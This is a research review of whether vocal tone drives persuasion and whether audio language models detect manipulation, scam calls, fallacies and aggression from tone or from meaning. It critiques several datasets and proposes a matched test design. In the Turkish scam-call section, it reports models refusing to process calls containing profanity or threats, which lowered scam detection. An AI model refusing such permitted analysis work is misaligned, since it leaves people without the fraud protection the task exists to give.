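Listeners who are not thinking carefully about a message may assume that a speaker who sounds confident is probably right. In one of the group's experiments, the researchers digitally raised or lowered the speaker's pitch. Some listeners had to remember an eight-digit number while they heard the message, and others listened without distraction and felt responsible for their answers. Both sets of listeners thought the lower voice sounded more confident. This confidence affected the distracted listeners' opinions directly, while it influenced the careful listeners' opinions by making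 their thoughts about the proposal more favourable.

A voice can also be evidence for what the speaker is saying. In another experiment, listeners heard about either a course in confident speaking or a course in photography. A low, fast voice improved opinions of the speaking course but not of the photography course. It is reasonable to doubt a course in confident speaking when the person describing it sounds hesitant, so not every influence of the voice on a careful listener is a bias.

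When listeners aren't already inclined to think a lot or a little about a message, the speaker's voice can affect how much they think. Falling intonation made strong arguments for a university policy more persuasive than rising intonation did, and made weak arguments less persuasive. Guyer and colleagues infer that listeners judged the confident speaker worth attending to, and so noticed how good or bad the arguments were. Very fast speech can have the opposite effect because it makes arguments harder to follow, which helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones.

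The last route is through people's trust in their own thoughts. In one experiment, students typed positive or negative thoughts about compulsory final exams while each keystroke played a high or a low tone. Low tones made the positive group more positive and the negative group more negative. There was no speaker whose knowledge the students could judge. The researchers found that low tones made students more confident in whatever they were already thinking.

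The same confident voice can therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on the message and what the listener already thinks. Listeners who suspect that a voice is influencing them may also overcorrect and favour the less confident speaker. A model that predicts persuasion from the voice alone has no information about the message or about the listener's existing views and suspicions.

### Stern and warm synthetic voices

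In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested voice styles closer to sternness and warmth. A synthetic female voice spoke Mandarin in several styles, including authoritative, friendly, emotional and urgent, each at a normal and an exaggerated strength. The voice recommended products or answers to 36 young adults in China as they used a mock shopping site and a question-answering site.

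The authoritative voice had the largest effect. In the shopping task, participants chose the promoted option 2.9% of the time with a neutral voice, 35.3% with the authoritative voice and 61.7% with an exaggerated version of it. Zhang and colleagues report the rise to 61.7% as an increase of more than 2,000%, which is correct but mostly reflects the low starting rate. In the question-answering task, the unexaggerated authoritative voice raised the choice of a false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%.

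Warmth had smaller and less consistent effects. On seven-point scales, the friendly voice raised willingness to buy from 2.88 to 3.23, and when it was used to discourage returns and bad reviews, the score for its influence rose from 3.29 to 3.85. But when it was used to make people believe an answer, trust fell from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant found it too casual for the subject. Across all the styles combined, willingness to buy did not differ significantly between the neutral, normal and exaggerated versions, so the evidence on buying is weak.

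Unlike Van Zant and Berger's results, these don't isolate the effect of the voice. Zhang and colleagues slightly adjusted the texts to suit each style, so the wording may have contributed. The study also had only 36 participants, who clicked on a mock site rather than spending their own money. It would need to be repeated with identical words before anyone could rely on the exact size of these large changes.

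### Measuring sternness and warmth

Unlike loudness, sternness and warmth have no unit of measurement. The standard GeMAPS list of vocal measurements includes neither, so researchers have to build them from other vocal properties, and they do so in different ways. Zhang and colleagues designed their authoritative voice to be low-pitched, slow and firm, with few pauses, while the confident speakers that Guyer and colleagues describe are low-pitched but fast. For the friendly voice, Zhang's team aimed for a slightly raised pitch, a moderate pace and a soft tone.

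The measured recordings didn't always match these designs.

| Voice | Average pitch | Loudness | Speech rate (sound onsets per second) | Harmonics-to-noise ratio (higher is clearer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 hertz | 67.9 decibels | 4.6 | 16.9 decibels |
| Authoritative, normal | 238 hertz | 69.2 decibels | 4.0 | 11.7 decibels |
| Authoritative, exaggerated | 222 hertz | 68.9 decibels | 3.9 | 12.6 decibels |
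| Friendly, normal | 225 hertz | 68.3 decibels | 3.9 | 17.2 decibels |
| Friendly, exaggerated | 259 hertz | 68.5 decibels | 4.3 | 16.7 decibels |

The normal friendly voice was lower in pitch than the normal authoritative one, although the researchers had intended the opposite. A program that identified sternness by low pitch would have confused the two. The voices hardly differed in loudness or speed. They differed most in voice quality, with the authoritative voice noisier and the friendly one clearer. This difference may be particular to one company's synthesiser, so it would be rash to define warmth by it.

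In a check separate from the main study, 24 listeners picked the intended style out of six 72% of the time. In the main study, participants found the authoritative voice the hardest to identify and often mistook other styles for emotional ones. Listeners will therefore disagree somewhat about labels such as "stern", even when the designer knows which style was intended.

A speaker's apparent gender can also affect how confident they sound. In *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence* (2023), about 200 students rated how confident people sounded when they answered questions with "yeah" or "no". The researchers edited recordings of women so that the pitch rose or fell at the end, and lowered copies of them into a male range. Students who heard one female voice and its lowered copy judged the female voice less confident than the copy when the pitch rose. This difference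 disappeared in groups that heard four voices of each kind, so the effect of apparent gender can depend on which other voices the listener has heard. A model trained on ratings from the first group could learn to treat rising pitch as a sign of lower confidence in women than in men.

### From delivery to intent, success and content

The voice contains some information about intent. Speakers who try to seem aggressive get much louder, and listeners are modestly able to tell when someone is trying to persuade them. But in these experiments, the researchers told the speakers what to attempt. Outside the laboratory, people also shout across a noisy street or speak firmly out of habit, and none of these studies measured how often a loud or stern speaker wants to intimidate anyone.

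How forceful a speaker sounds is also a poor predictor of whether they persuade. In Van Zant and Berger's fourth experiment, the persuasive readings worked even though they made speakers seem slightly pushier, and listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task. In the Mandarin study, a normal urgent voice raised willingness to buy from 3.50 to 3.74, but the exaggerated version lowered it to 3.24. One participant said they began to resist when the urgency became too intense. A classifier that gave the highest persuasion score to the most forceful delivery would rank deliveries like these in the wrong order.

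Listeners can learn even less from the voice about the content of speech. Tone is weakly linked to whether a statement is true, because people who are unsure often sound unsure. Guyer and colleagues cite a trivia experiment in which people who gave wrong answers used rising intonation twice as often as falling. But a speaker can be sincerely confident and wrong, and a synthetic voice can sound authoritative whatever the text, as it did to the participants who accepted false answers.

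A listener can tell from a yell that someone sounds angry, and perhaps that he is strong, but not whether he is making a threat or what he is threatening to do. Similarly, speakers in Van Zant and Berger's experiments changed how convincing a review sounded without changing any of its claims. Loudness, sternness and warmth are therefore reasonable evidence of the impression a speaker makes, but weak evidence of what the speaker is threatening or arguing.

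## Does a model detect spoken manipulation by tone rather than by meaning?

*Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi‑Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audio language model can detect manipulation in spoken film dialogue. The model missed most of it, and when it did report manipulation, it usually named intimidation or persuasion. The researchers suggested that it was hearing loud, stern voices as intimidation and warm voices as persuasion. That would be an acoustic shortcut, because the labels concern what the characters say. But the experiment did not separate tone from words, and several of its details count against this explanation.

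### From film scripts to synthetic speech

The dialogues come from *MentalManip*, a set of 4,000 excerpts from film scripts. *MentalManip* defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone psychologically. To build their spoken collection, SpeechMentalManip, Chen, Liang and colleagues used the 2,915 dialogues on which the original annotators had all agreed. They generated each turn separately with ElevenLabs' speech synthesiser, then joined the turns with silences of a fifth of a second and normalised the loudness. They couldn't easily use the films' own sound because the scripts have no timestamps and film licences would have prevented them from sharing the clips.

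The synthesiser used six ElevenLabs voices, four female and two male, and each character kept one voice throughout. The procedure assigns voices by speaker number, so a gangster's voice may not suit the role. It also doesn't tell the synthesiser to sound threatening or tender, so any sternness or warmth in the clips is what the synthesiser produced from the text.

In SpeechMentalManip, the label and the sound both come from the transcript, so a perfect reader of the transcript would gain nothing by listening. In a film, by contrast, an actor's sneer may show that a compliment is an insult, and that is lost in the transcript. A model could still use tone as a shortcut if the synthesiser reads threats more harshly than small talk, but the researchers did not measure whether it does.

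### What the model caught and missed

The researchers gave the model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, four example recordings, two with manipulation and two without, and asked whether a new recording contained "clear evidence of manipulation". They did not define manipulation or any of the tactics in the prompt. Because the model's answers varied from run to run, they ran it five times on each recording and took the majority answer.

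The paper's results cover 250 of the 609 manipulative clips it describes, plus 90 non-manipulative clips. The model flagged 87 of the manipulative clips (34.8%) and correctly cleared 74 of the others (82.2%). These two rates average 58.5%, compared with 50% for any strategy that ignores the recording. The model flagged manipulative clips about twice as often as the others. A gap this large would arise by chance well under one time in a hundred, so something in the recordings was influencing its answers.

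The model also labelled each flagged clip with one of eleven tactics. The first column of figures below gives each tactic's share of the original labels in the wider dataset.

| Tactic | Share of original labels | Correct detections (87) | False alarms (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or seduction | 25.9% | 26 (29.9%) | 9 (56.3%) |
| Shaming or belittlement | 16.4% | 12 (13.8%) | 0 |
| Accusation | 15.4% | 4 (4.6%) | 1 (6.3%) |
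| Intimidation | 13.7% | 43 (49.4%) | 6 (37.5%) |
| Rationalisation | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Brandishing anger | 5.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Playing servant role | 1.3% | 2 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Four other tactics | 12.7% | 0 | 0 |

Chen, Liang and colleagues argue that the model defaulted to naming the tactics that are easiest to hear. Intimidation tends to come with a loud, stern voice and persuasion with a warm one, whereas rationalisation and denial depend on meaning and may barely affect the voice. This is a sensible guess, since human listeners also hear aggression in loud voices.

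### Does the tactic pattern point to tone?

The model named intimidation in 43 of the 87 correct detections. At the original annotators' rate, it would have done so in about 12, so the difference needs an explanation. It named persuasion in 26, close to the roughly 23 expected at the annotators' rate, so the suggestion about warmth has almost nothing to explain among the correct detections. Persuasion is more prominent among the false alarms, but there are only 16 of those, and a harmless dialogue has no correct tactic to compare with the model's choice.

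Even the model's excess of intimidation labels could come from the words. If the 250 clips resemble the wider dataset, about 34 of them involve intimidation. A model that looks for "clear evidence" might catch most of these, because an open threat is easier to recognise than a subtle excuse, in writing as well as in speech. At least nine of the 43 clips it labelled as intimidation would still be mistakes. The researchers do not report how many of the 43 the original annotators had also labelled that way, so the number of mistakes could be much higher.

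The model also never chose "brandishing anger", the tactic one would most expect to hear in a raised voice. This does not fit well with the idea that the model chose whichever tactics were most audible, but it isn't decisive, since a model that relies on tone could classify every angry voice as intimidation.

Overall loudness is an unlikely cue, because the researchers normalised it when they assembled the clips. Harshness or tension in a voice can remain after this step, as can changes in volume within a clip, so the model might still have detected something like sternness. The researchers did not measure the pitch, loudness or voice quality of the clips the model labelled as intimidation, or alter these properties to see whether its answers changed.

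### A scoring rule that changes the answers

The tactic counts don't always record the model's first choice. In each run, the program ranked the tactics by the probability that the model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each name. The program took the second choice if "none" came first or if the top two were less than three percentage points apart.

Suppose the model gives "none" a probability of 60%, intimidation 15% and persuasion 12%. The program records intimidation, although the most probable answer was that no tactic applied. It also records intimidation if persuasion has 31% and intimidation 29%. The researchers took a majority over five runs, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a rule that applies in every run. They do not report how often the rule changed an answer, so some of the 43 cases of intimidation may have been the model's second most probable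 answer.

Scoring by the first token also can't distinguish "playing servant role" from "playing victim role", because both begin with the same word. We can therefore conclude little from the model detecting "playing servant role" twice and never detecting "playing victim role".

### Evidence that the model used the words

The model had to support each tactic it named with a quote from the recording. The paper prints four false alarms with their transcripts. In one, a character says "I'm in love with you. How do you like that?", and the model called this persuasion or seduction. In another, a man advises a friend to leave a woman waiting until she is worried, then "come up from behind and touch her neck", and the model called this intimidation. A reader with only the transcript could easily make the same mistakes, and in the second case the speaker is describing a way to manipulate someone,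 though not the person he is talking to.

In a third example, a character says "Don't answer me. Say what I say." The model labeled this command persuasion, though a model that relies on sternness might be expected to label it intimidation. The model also chose persuasion for the fourth example, which is about a love potion that will wear off within a day.

These quotations show that the model could recognize the words, but not that the words determined its answer, because it chose the tactic first and then had to find a quotation to fit. The four cases, which the researchers chose, also can't show what happened in the other 99 clips the model flagged.

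The researchers did not run Qwen2.5-Omni on the transcripts, which would have been the simplest and most useful comparison to add. They compared its results with earlier results from other models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which classified 72.4% of written dialogues correctly, and a version of Llama 2 trained on the task, which reached 76.8%. Qwen may have missed more manipulation because it was listening rather than reading, or because it is a weaker model. If it named intimidation just as often when reading, tone would not be needed to explain the excess.

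Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest other explanations for the pattern. The model may have relied on the names of the tactics, since "intimidation" is a more familiar term than "playing servant role". The clips are short and may leave out the context that makes a remark manipulative or harmless. The synthesiser may have distorted or exaggerated the delivery. Some tactics are also rare, and others, such as accusation and shaming, overlap. Any of these could contribute, but the experiment doesn't show which matter most.

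### Two models that flagged too much

The researchers chose Qwen partly because SALMONN and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept labelling harmless clips as manipulative in early trials. The researchers say these two models reacted to general safety cues such as an agitated voice. This claim is more directly about tone than anything in the main results, but they give no figures for it and describe no test that separated an agitated voice from agitated words.

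The study left out these models so that false alarms would not swamp the analysis, which is reasonable if the aim is to study how a model chooses tactics. But if some models do treat agitation as manipulation, the study excluded the ones most likely to show it.

### People also struggled with the recordings

Eight student volunteers judged 100 of the dialogues, some as transcripts and some as audio. The original annotators had labelled half of these dialogues manipulative. The volunteers' majority judgements matched the original labels for 72 dialogues when they read them and 56 when they listened, compared with about 50 expected from guessing.

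| Who judged | Flagged among originally manipulative dialogues | Flagged among the others |
|---|---|---|
| People reading transcripts | 62% (31 of 50) | 18% (9 of 50) |
| People listening to the synthetic audio | 56% (28 of 50) | 44% (22 of 50) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni listening | 35% (87 of 250) | 18% (16 of 90) |

Listening had little effect on how many manipulative dialogues people flagged, but it more than doubled their false alarms. The model flagged dialogues much less often. Its detection rate was 17 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, compared with 12 points for human listeners, so it distinguished dialogues originally labeled manipulative from the rest about as well as they did. The model and the volunteers judged different sets of clips, and the human sample is small, so these figures don't show that the model was better. They do suggest that its low detection rate is due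 to the recordings and the labels as well as the model itself.

The researchers think the original labels may miss intentions conveyed by tone, hesitation or emphasis. That could be true of the actors in the films, but the synthesiser worked only from the text, so its hesitations can't reveal what a character secretly meant. The volunteers may have heard menace that the synthesiser added by accident, or found a conversation between unfamiliar voices harder to follow than a transcript. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because the volunteers answered only yes or no.

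It is less clear whether listeners disagreed with one another more than readers did. The researchers focused on the four annotators who agreed best in each condition. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, fell from 0.526 for text to 0.422 for audio. Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure, was almost the same for both, at 0.513 and 0.514.

### Scam calls and deception

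Scam calls pose the same central difficulty as SpeechMentalManip, since a fraudulent caller may both sound urgent and say urgent things. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 100 Turkish calls from YouTube, half of them scams, as audio and as transcripts, a comparison that SpeechMentalManip lacks. Performance was nearly perfect in both forms. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed scams and false alarms, was about 0.99 for transcripts and 0.97 for audio. Most of the difference came from models refusing to process calls with profanity or threats, because the researchers counted refusals as missed scams.

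Eren and colleagues suspect that shouting and an aggressive tone triggered the refusals, because the same words caused fewer refusals as text. But a company might also apply stricter filters to audio than to text. The researchers did not test a calm reading of the same calls, which would help to distinguish these explanations. If tone is the cause, an aggressive voice makes these systems miss scams rather than raise false alarms.

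*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using generated Chinese calls in matched groups. Within each group, the fraudulent and lawful calls have the same characters and opening, including early talk of risk, and differ only in what the caller later asks for. Three text classifiers achieved a perfect score of 1 when separating fraud from unrelated calls and from ordinary service calls, but scored only 0.65 to 0.68 on the matched calls. The perfect scores evidently came from differences in topic or wording that have little to do with fraud.

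The researchers then gave large models 900 calls, two-thirds of them fraudulent, in each of two monthly sets. Many models answered "fraud" almost every time, which gives 67% accuracy even if a model cannot recognise a lawful call. Qwen3-Omni did this with audio, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did it with only transcripts, so a model can flag too many conversations without any voice input. The models that Chen, Liang and colleagues rejected could also have over-flagged for reasons other than voice, so their remark about agitated voices needs to be checked by comparison with transcripts.

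Liu and colleagues tested Gemini Pro on both audio and transcripts of calls. It caught 98% of the frauds from audio and 90% from transcripts in the June set, and 90% and 81% in the July set. The audio may have made it more likely to answer "fraud", but speech-recognition errors in the transcripts could also have hidden some of the evidence. In all four conditions, its overall accuracy was below the 67% it would have reached by always answering "fraud".

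Some developers credit tone for the success of their detectors without measuring its effect separately. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026) presents an audio language model trained to reason about possible scams, and argues that transcripts lose vocal tone and emotional stress. The model's best fraud score was 90.2 out of 100, compared with 79.3 for DeepSeek R1 reading transcripts. But only the audio model had been trained on this task, so the comparison doesn't show how much tone contributed. In a case study, the paper credits the model with detecting a mismatch between a calm voice and an urgent purpose. The calls come from *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025) and were produced with a speech synthesiser, so the calm voice isn't evidence of how a real scammer sounds.

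A detector can also succeed without using tone or meaning. In *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on only the sound of synthetic English calls. Given a random scam call and a random legitimate one, it scored the scam higher more than 99% of the time. A classifier that used only call length did so 86% of the time, with three training runs combined. The full detector clearly used more than length, but its speech encoder may have supplied information about the words as well as the tone.

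Other synthetic collections have similar limits. For *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection*, Hmimou, Tabaa and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 scam and legitimate calls, using one voice per language and fixed settings for pitch, speed and volume. Annotators labelled each call's emotional tone, with categories such as "manipulative" and "authoritative", with the transcript in front of them. Because the voices had so little deliberate variation, the labels probably depend heavily on the words. The researchers warn against treating the synthetic prosody as evidence of how people behave.

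Hmimou, Jabel and colleagues (2026), in *VISH-DARIJA-TTS*, varied the delivery of Moroccan Arabic calls by using prompts that specify emotions. But they gave male voices to scam callers whose gender the script left open. A detector trained on these calls could learn to associate male voices with fraud, though the researchers did not test this.

Research on subtler deception has not isolated the voice either. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses clips of up to twelve seconds from films and social games, with labels for six ways of handling information, such as withholding, evasion and fabrication. An older model, Qwen2-Audio, received only the sound and scored 0.058 out of 1. It would have scored almost exactly the same by answering "selective withholding" every time, so the result doesn't show that it used tone. The better models also saw the video, so their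 scores don't show how much they relied on the voice. The labels often depend on facts from elsewhere in the film, which tone of voice could not reliably supply.

### How to test the explanation

The tone shortcut in SpeechMentalManip is therefore a hypothesis, but a first check would be simple. Chen, Liang and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers could compare the tactics Qwen2.5-Omni picks from the transcripts with those it picked from the audio. They could also measure whether the clips it labeled as intimidation sound harsher than the rest, though a correlation would not prove that the model relied on harshness.

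A proper test has to vary the words and the voice separately. Researchers could write 100 pairs of short dialogues that differ in one line, like the matched scam calls. In one version a landlord says "Pay by Friday or I'll tell your wife where you were", and in the other "Pay by Friday or I'll have to send a reminder". Actors would record all 200 dialogues in a neutral, a stern and a warm voice, for 600 recordings. One group of people would read the transcripts to confirm which versions are manipulative, and another would confirm that the voices sound as intended.

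The same model would then judge the recordings and the transcripts. Two differences matter most:

effect of tone = share flagged in a stern voice − share flagged in a neutral voice, with the same words

effect of words = share of manipulative versions flagged − share of harmless versions flagged, in the same voice

The invented figures below show the share of recordings that three different models might flag.

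| Invented model | Harmless words, neutral voice | Harmless words, stern voice | Manipulative words, neutral voice | Manipulative words, stern voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows tone | 15% | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Follows words | 15% | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses both | 15% | 35% | 50% | 70% |

The second column of figures best shows whether the model uses tone as a shortcut, because a reminder about the rent isn't manipulative even in a stern voice. With 200 dialogues, the test could detect fairly small effects. If a stern voice changed 30 answers from "no" to "yes" and 10 from "yes" to "no", the effect would be only 10 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments.

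A second test is which tactic the model chooses. A model that follows tone should call a warmly spoken threat "persuasion" and a sternly spoken compliment "intimidation", while a model that follows words should do the opposite. The researchers would need to record the model's first choice, including "none", and score the full name of each tactic. They could repeat the question with different names, such as "threat" for "intimidation", to see how much the wording matters. They could also compare the original recordings with copies set to equal loudness to see whether volume has its own effect.

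The test should include SALMONN and Gemini as well as Qwen, since the suspicion about agitated voices is strongest for those two. It should also group ambiguous lines, such as "You should think about your family", separately, because a model isn't making a mistake if its answer to these changes with the tone of voice.

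## Can persuasion and aggression be predicted from sound alone?

SpeechMentalManip uses synthesised voices, so it can't show how delivery relates to content when people argue. Recordings of debates and quarrels are better evidence. Classifiers that use only the sound of these recordings usually predict persuasion and aggression better than chance, though seldom by much. In debates, words predict persuasion better than the voice does, but in one collection of improvised quarrels, the voice was the better predictor of escalation. The evidence is thin, because few studies compare words and voice on the same recordings, and many of them may have the same speakers in the training and test data.

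### Scores in debating tournaments

Nguyen, Vente and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical and Demographic Cues to Persuasiveness in Competitive Debate Speeches*, collected 674 speeches from top university debating tournaments. The organisers assigned the topics and sides, and panels of three to five trained judges scored each seven-minute speech on a scale from 50 to 100. The rules required the judges to consider only the strength of the argument.

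The researchers used linear regression to predict the scores from different kinds of information. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for. The last column converts R² into a typical error, using the scores' standard deviation of 4.1 points.

| Information used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average) | 0 | 4.1 points |
| Sound, such as pitch and loudness | 0.18 | 3.7 points |
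| Demographics of speakers and judges | 0.24 | 3.6 points |
| Words | 0.31 | 3.4 points |
| Words and demographics | 0.40 | 3.2 points |

The sound of a speech partly predicts its score, but less well than the words do, and less well than facts such as the rank of the speaker's university and the number of women on the panel. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much sound adds to a prediction from the words. A model with both would stay near 0.31 if the voice and the words gave the same information about the score, and would reach about 0.49 if their information didn't overlap. None of the leading predictors in the 0.40 model is acoustic.

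The word model counted things such as long words and nouns, which went with higher scores, and hedges and fillers such as "um", which went with lower ones. It did not assess the arguments either, and a count of "um" measures fluency at least as much as content.

Most of the leading acoustic predictors were measures of loudness, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that varying loudness matters. The individual weights are hard to interpret because the model included the minimum loudness, the 20th percentile and the gap between them, whose large weights mostly cancel out. Loudness in a YouTube video also depends on the microphone, and recording quality differed between competitions. If one tournament had both louder recordings and more generous judges, the model could have used loudness to identify the tournament.

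Gender does not explain the result. Adjusting the acoustic measures for the speaker's gender hardly changed R², and a model of the 475 speeches by men also reached 0.18. For the 199 speeches by women, R² was only 0.06, but it varied too much between tests to conclude that judges ignore women's voices. A more serious concern is that the training and test data may well include the same speakers. The researchers repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the speeches and tested on the rest. Debaters speak in several rounds of a tournament, and the researchers don't mention keeping each debater's speeches together.

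### Why prediction does not prove a shortcut

An R² of 0.18 could arise in at least three ways. Debaters who prepare well may have better arguments and also speak more fluently, so their voices would predict their scores even if the judges ignored how they sounded. The judges may break the rules and reward a confident voice, as Van Zant and Berger's listeners were swayed by one. Or the recordings of the stronger rounds may be louder.

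If preparation is the explanation, a model that scores arguments by voice is using an acoustic shortcut, and it will underrate a well-prepared debater who mumbles. If the judges reward confidence, the voice is partly a real cause of the score, so a model can use it to predict the score, but the prediction would still be a poor measure of argument quality. If the microphones are responsible, the model is relying on a dataset artefact. Researchers would need several deliveries of the same speech to distinguish these explanations, and this collection doesn't have them.

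A regression also shows only what someone could predict from the sound, not how another system, such as an audio language model, reaches its judgment of the same speech.

### Audience votes

On the Chinese television show Qipashuo, 100 audience members vote for or against a proposition and can change sides during the debate. *M2P2* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) predicted how the votes would stand after each speech in 21 episodes. Its typical error was about 13 votes out of 100 with the words alone or the sound alone, 14 with the speaker's face alone, and 10 or 11 with all three. It left out the acoustic coefficient most closely tied to energy, so overall volume probably isn't what made the sound useful.

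The apparent near tie between voice and words may come from two other inputs that every version of the model received: the number of votes before the speech and the length of the speech. The comparison doesn't include a model with only those two inputs. If most speeches change few votes, such a model might do about as well, and the tie would then be little evidence about the effect of either voice or words. Some debaters also appear in several episodes, so a model could learn that a particular debater's voice tends to win votes, even though Bai and colleagues always tested on later episodes than they trained on.

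On the American debate show Intelligence Squared, their full model correctly predicted whether a one-minute clip came from the winning side 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They don't break this result down by channel. *Werewolf Among Us* (2022), a study of persuasion in a game where players try to identify a hidden enemy, used words and video but left sound to future work.

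### Fallacies in presidential debates

A fallacy is an error of reasoning, so the words should matter more than the voice in identifying one. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to sort fallacious sentences from US presidential debates into six types, such as personal attacks, appeals to emotion and appeals to authority. Entries were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type equal weight. The best score was 0.486 with text alone, 0.356 with audio alone and 0.461 with both, so adding audio did not raise the best score.

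Calbucura, Guillen and Barriere (2025), in *A Simple Method to Enhance Pre-trained Language Models with Speech Tokens*, did get a benefit from sound on the same test. They used a speech tokeniser, a network that turns each fiftieth of a second of sound into eight codes. The first code mostly captures the words, and the other seven mostly capture the voice. Ten seconds of speech produces about 4,000 codes, which would far outnumber the 30 or so text tokens in a sentence. They therefore used a simple statistical model to select only the few dozen codes most useful for identifying fallacies, then trained a small version of the language model Llama on those codes together with the transcript.

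| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.523 |
| Transcript and randomly chosen voice codes | 0.539 |
| Transcript and selected voice codes | 0.548 |
| Transcript, five models combined | 0.537 |
| Transcript and selected voice codes, five models combined | 0.592 |

Randomly chosen codes gave about two-thirds of the single-model improvement, so most of the gain apparently came from having audio codes at all, not from finding the most informative ones. The test is also small and uneven. Of its 229 fallacies, 142 are appeals to emotion, 16 are appeals to authority and 9 are slogans. Because each type counts equally in the score, getting one more slogan right could raise it by more than 0.01.

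Calbucura and colleagues also checked examples by hand. Where sound had helped the model recognise an appeal to authority, the speaker's voice was assertive and monotonous. In appeals to emotion, the voice varied more and sometimes trembled. The pattern is plausible, since a candidate may sound flatter when quoting economists than when describing a grieving family, but the researchers did not measure it across the dataset, and 16 appeals to authority are too few to establish it.

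The labels are uncertain too. Two annotators with expertise in argument analysis labelled the test debates, and they agreed only moderately on the type of fallacy, with a kappa of about 0.5 overall and 0.34 for appeals to authority.

Sound might also help by identifying the speaker. The test sentences come from Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris in 2024. Mancini and colleagues describe training debates from 1960 to 2016, a period that includes Trump's first campaign. A model could learn to recognise his voice and the fallacies he tends to use, which would improve its score without any understanding of tone.

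### Overt and covert aggression

In *Aggression in Hindi and English Speech*, Kumar, Ojha and colleagues (2022) studied political speeches and television debates. Annotators marked stretches of speech as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive. The researchers then compared nine acoustic measures across about 1,570 samples in each language. These included pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer, spectral flux (how much the spectrum changes from moment to moment) and several measures of rhythm.

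| Comparison | Measures that differed on average |
|---|---|
| Overt and non-aggressive | All nine |
| Overt and covert | Loudness, spectral flux, shimmer, length of voiced and voiceless stretches, and (less certainly) jitter |
| Covert and non-aggressive | Pitch, shimmer and (less certainly) jitter |

In both languages, loudness distinguished overt aggression from ordinary speech but didn't distinguish covert aggression, so a detector that relied on loudness would miss covert aggression. The link between loudness and overt aggression is partly true by definition, because the annotators worked from their own impressions and were told to count speech as overtly aggressive if its prosody "sounds" aggressive. Loudness is therefore legitimate evidence for this label, but the result doesn't show that loud speakers intend harm.

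The team also trained classifiers on a larger set of recordings, using only acoustic features. They started with shimmer, the one measure that clearly separated all three groups, and added others step by step.

| Features or result | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "non-aggressive" | 51.9% | 67.7% |
| Shimmer | 51.9% | 67.7% |
| Shimmer, pitch and jitter | 58.0% | 67.7% |
| Shimmer, pitch, jitter and loudness | 63.7% | 67.7% |
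| All 88 GeMAPS features | 66.3% | 73.4% |
| Overt samples found by the full classifier | 252 of 375 | 67 of 222 |
| Covert samples found by the full classifier | 0 of 58 | 0 of 35 |

Classifiers that used only shimmer were no more accurate than ones that ignored the recording. Two groups can differ reliably on average and still overlap too much for the difference to help classify a single clip. Adding loudness improved the English classifier by almost six percentage points but did not improve the Hindi one.

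Neither classifier detected any covert aggression, and both mostly labelled it non-aggressive. This may be because the voice carries few signs of it, or because covert samples were rare. They made up only 4% of the Hindi samples and 7% of the English ones, so a classifier trained for overall accuracy loses little by never choosing that label. Kumar and colleagues did not test a classifier on the transcripts, so their study can't show whether the words would have revealed the covert aggression that the classifiers missed in the voice.

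Some of the accuracy may also come from how the researchers built the collection. Non-aggressive samples were generally much longer than overtly aggressive ones, and the researchers suspect that length caused some of the errors. They describe the political speeches as largely aggressive, so the model might classify a clip as aggressive because it has the echo of a rally. They also don't say whether the same politicians or broadcasts appear in both the training and test data.

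### Quarrels at a service desk and on trains

A Dutch collection allows a direct comparison of sound and words, and its training and test clips come from different settings. In *The INTERSPEECH 2021 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, Schuller, Batliner and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to rate short clips as low, medium or high in escalation. In the training clips, eight actors improvised disputes at a service desk. In the test clips, 13 actors improvised harassment, theft and fare-dodging on trains. Four raters judged stress in the service desk clips from sound and video, and seven judged aggression in the train clips from sound.

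The best acoustic model averaged 59.8% correct across the three levels, compared with 47.2% for the best word-based model and 33% for guessing. This is the clearest advantage for sound among these studies. It is also less likely to reflect familiar voices or rooms, although Schuller and colleagues don't say whether any actors took part in both sets. The same acoustic model had scored 70.6% on other service-desk clips, so some of what it learned may not have carried over to trains, but the change from stress ratings to aggression ratings could also explain the drop.

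Zhou, Xu and Li (2021) used the service-desk clips in *Detecting Escalation Level from Speech with Transfer Learning and Acoustic-Lexical Information Fusion*. Training a network first on acted emotional speech raised its score from 71% to 81%. The words alone gave about 45%, and adding them to the best acoustic model did not improve its score. These figures are less reliable than a result on new data because they come from 117 clips that the team also used to compare its models, and only 15 of those clips showed high escalation.

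When Zhou and colleagues removed background noise from the clips, they sounded clearer to people, but the model did significantly worse. Either the noise contained clues to the level of escalation or the cleaning damaged the speech. If the noise contained clues, part of the model's success came from background sound rather than from voices.

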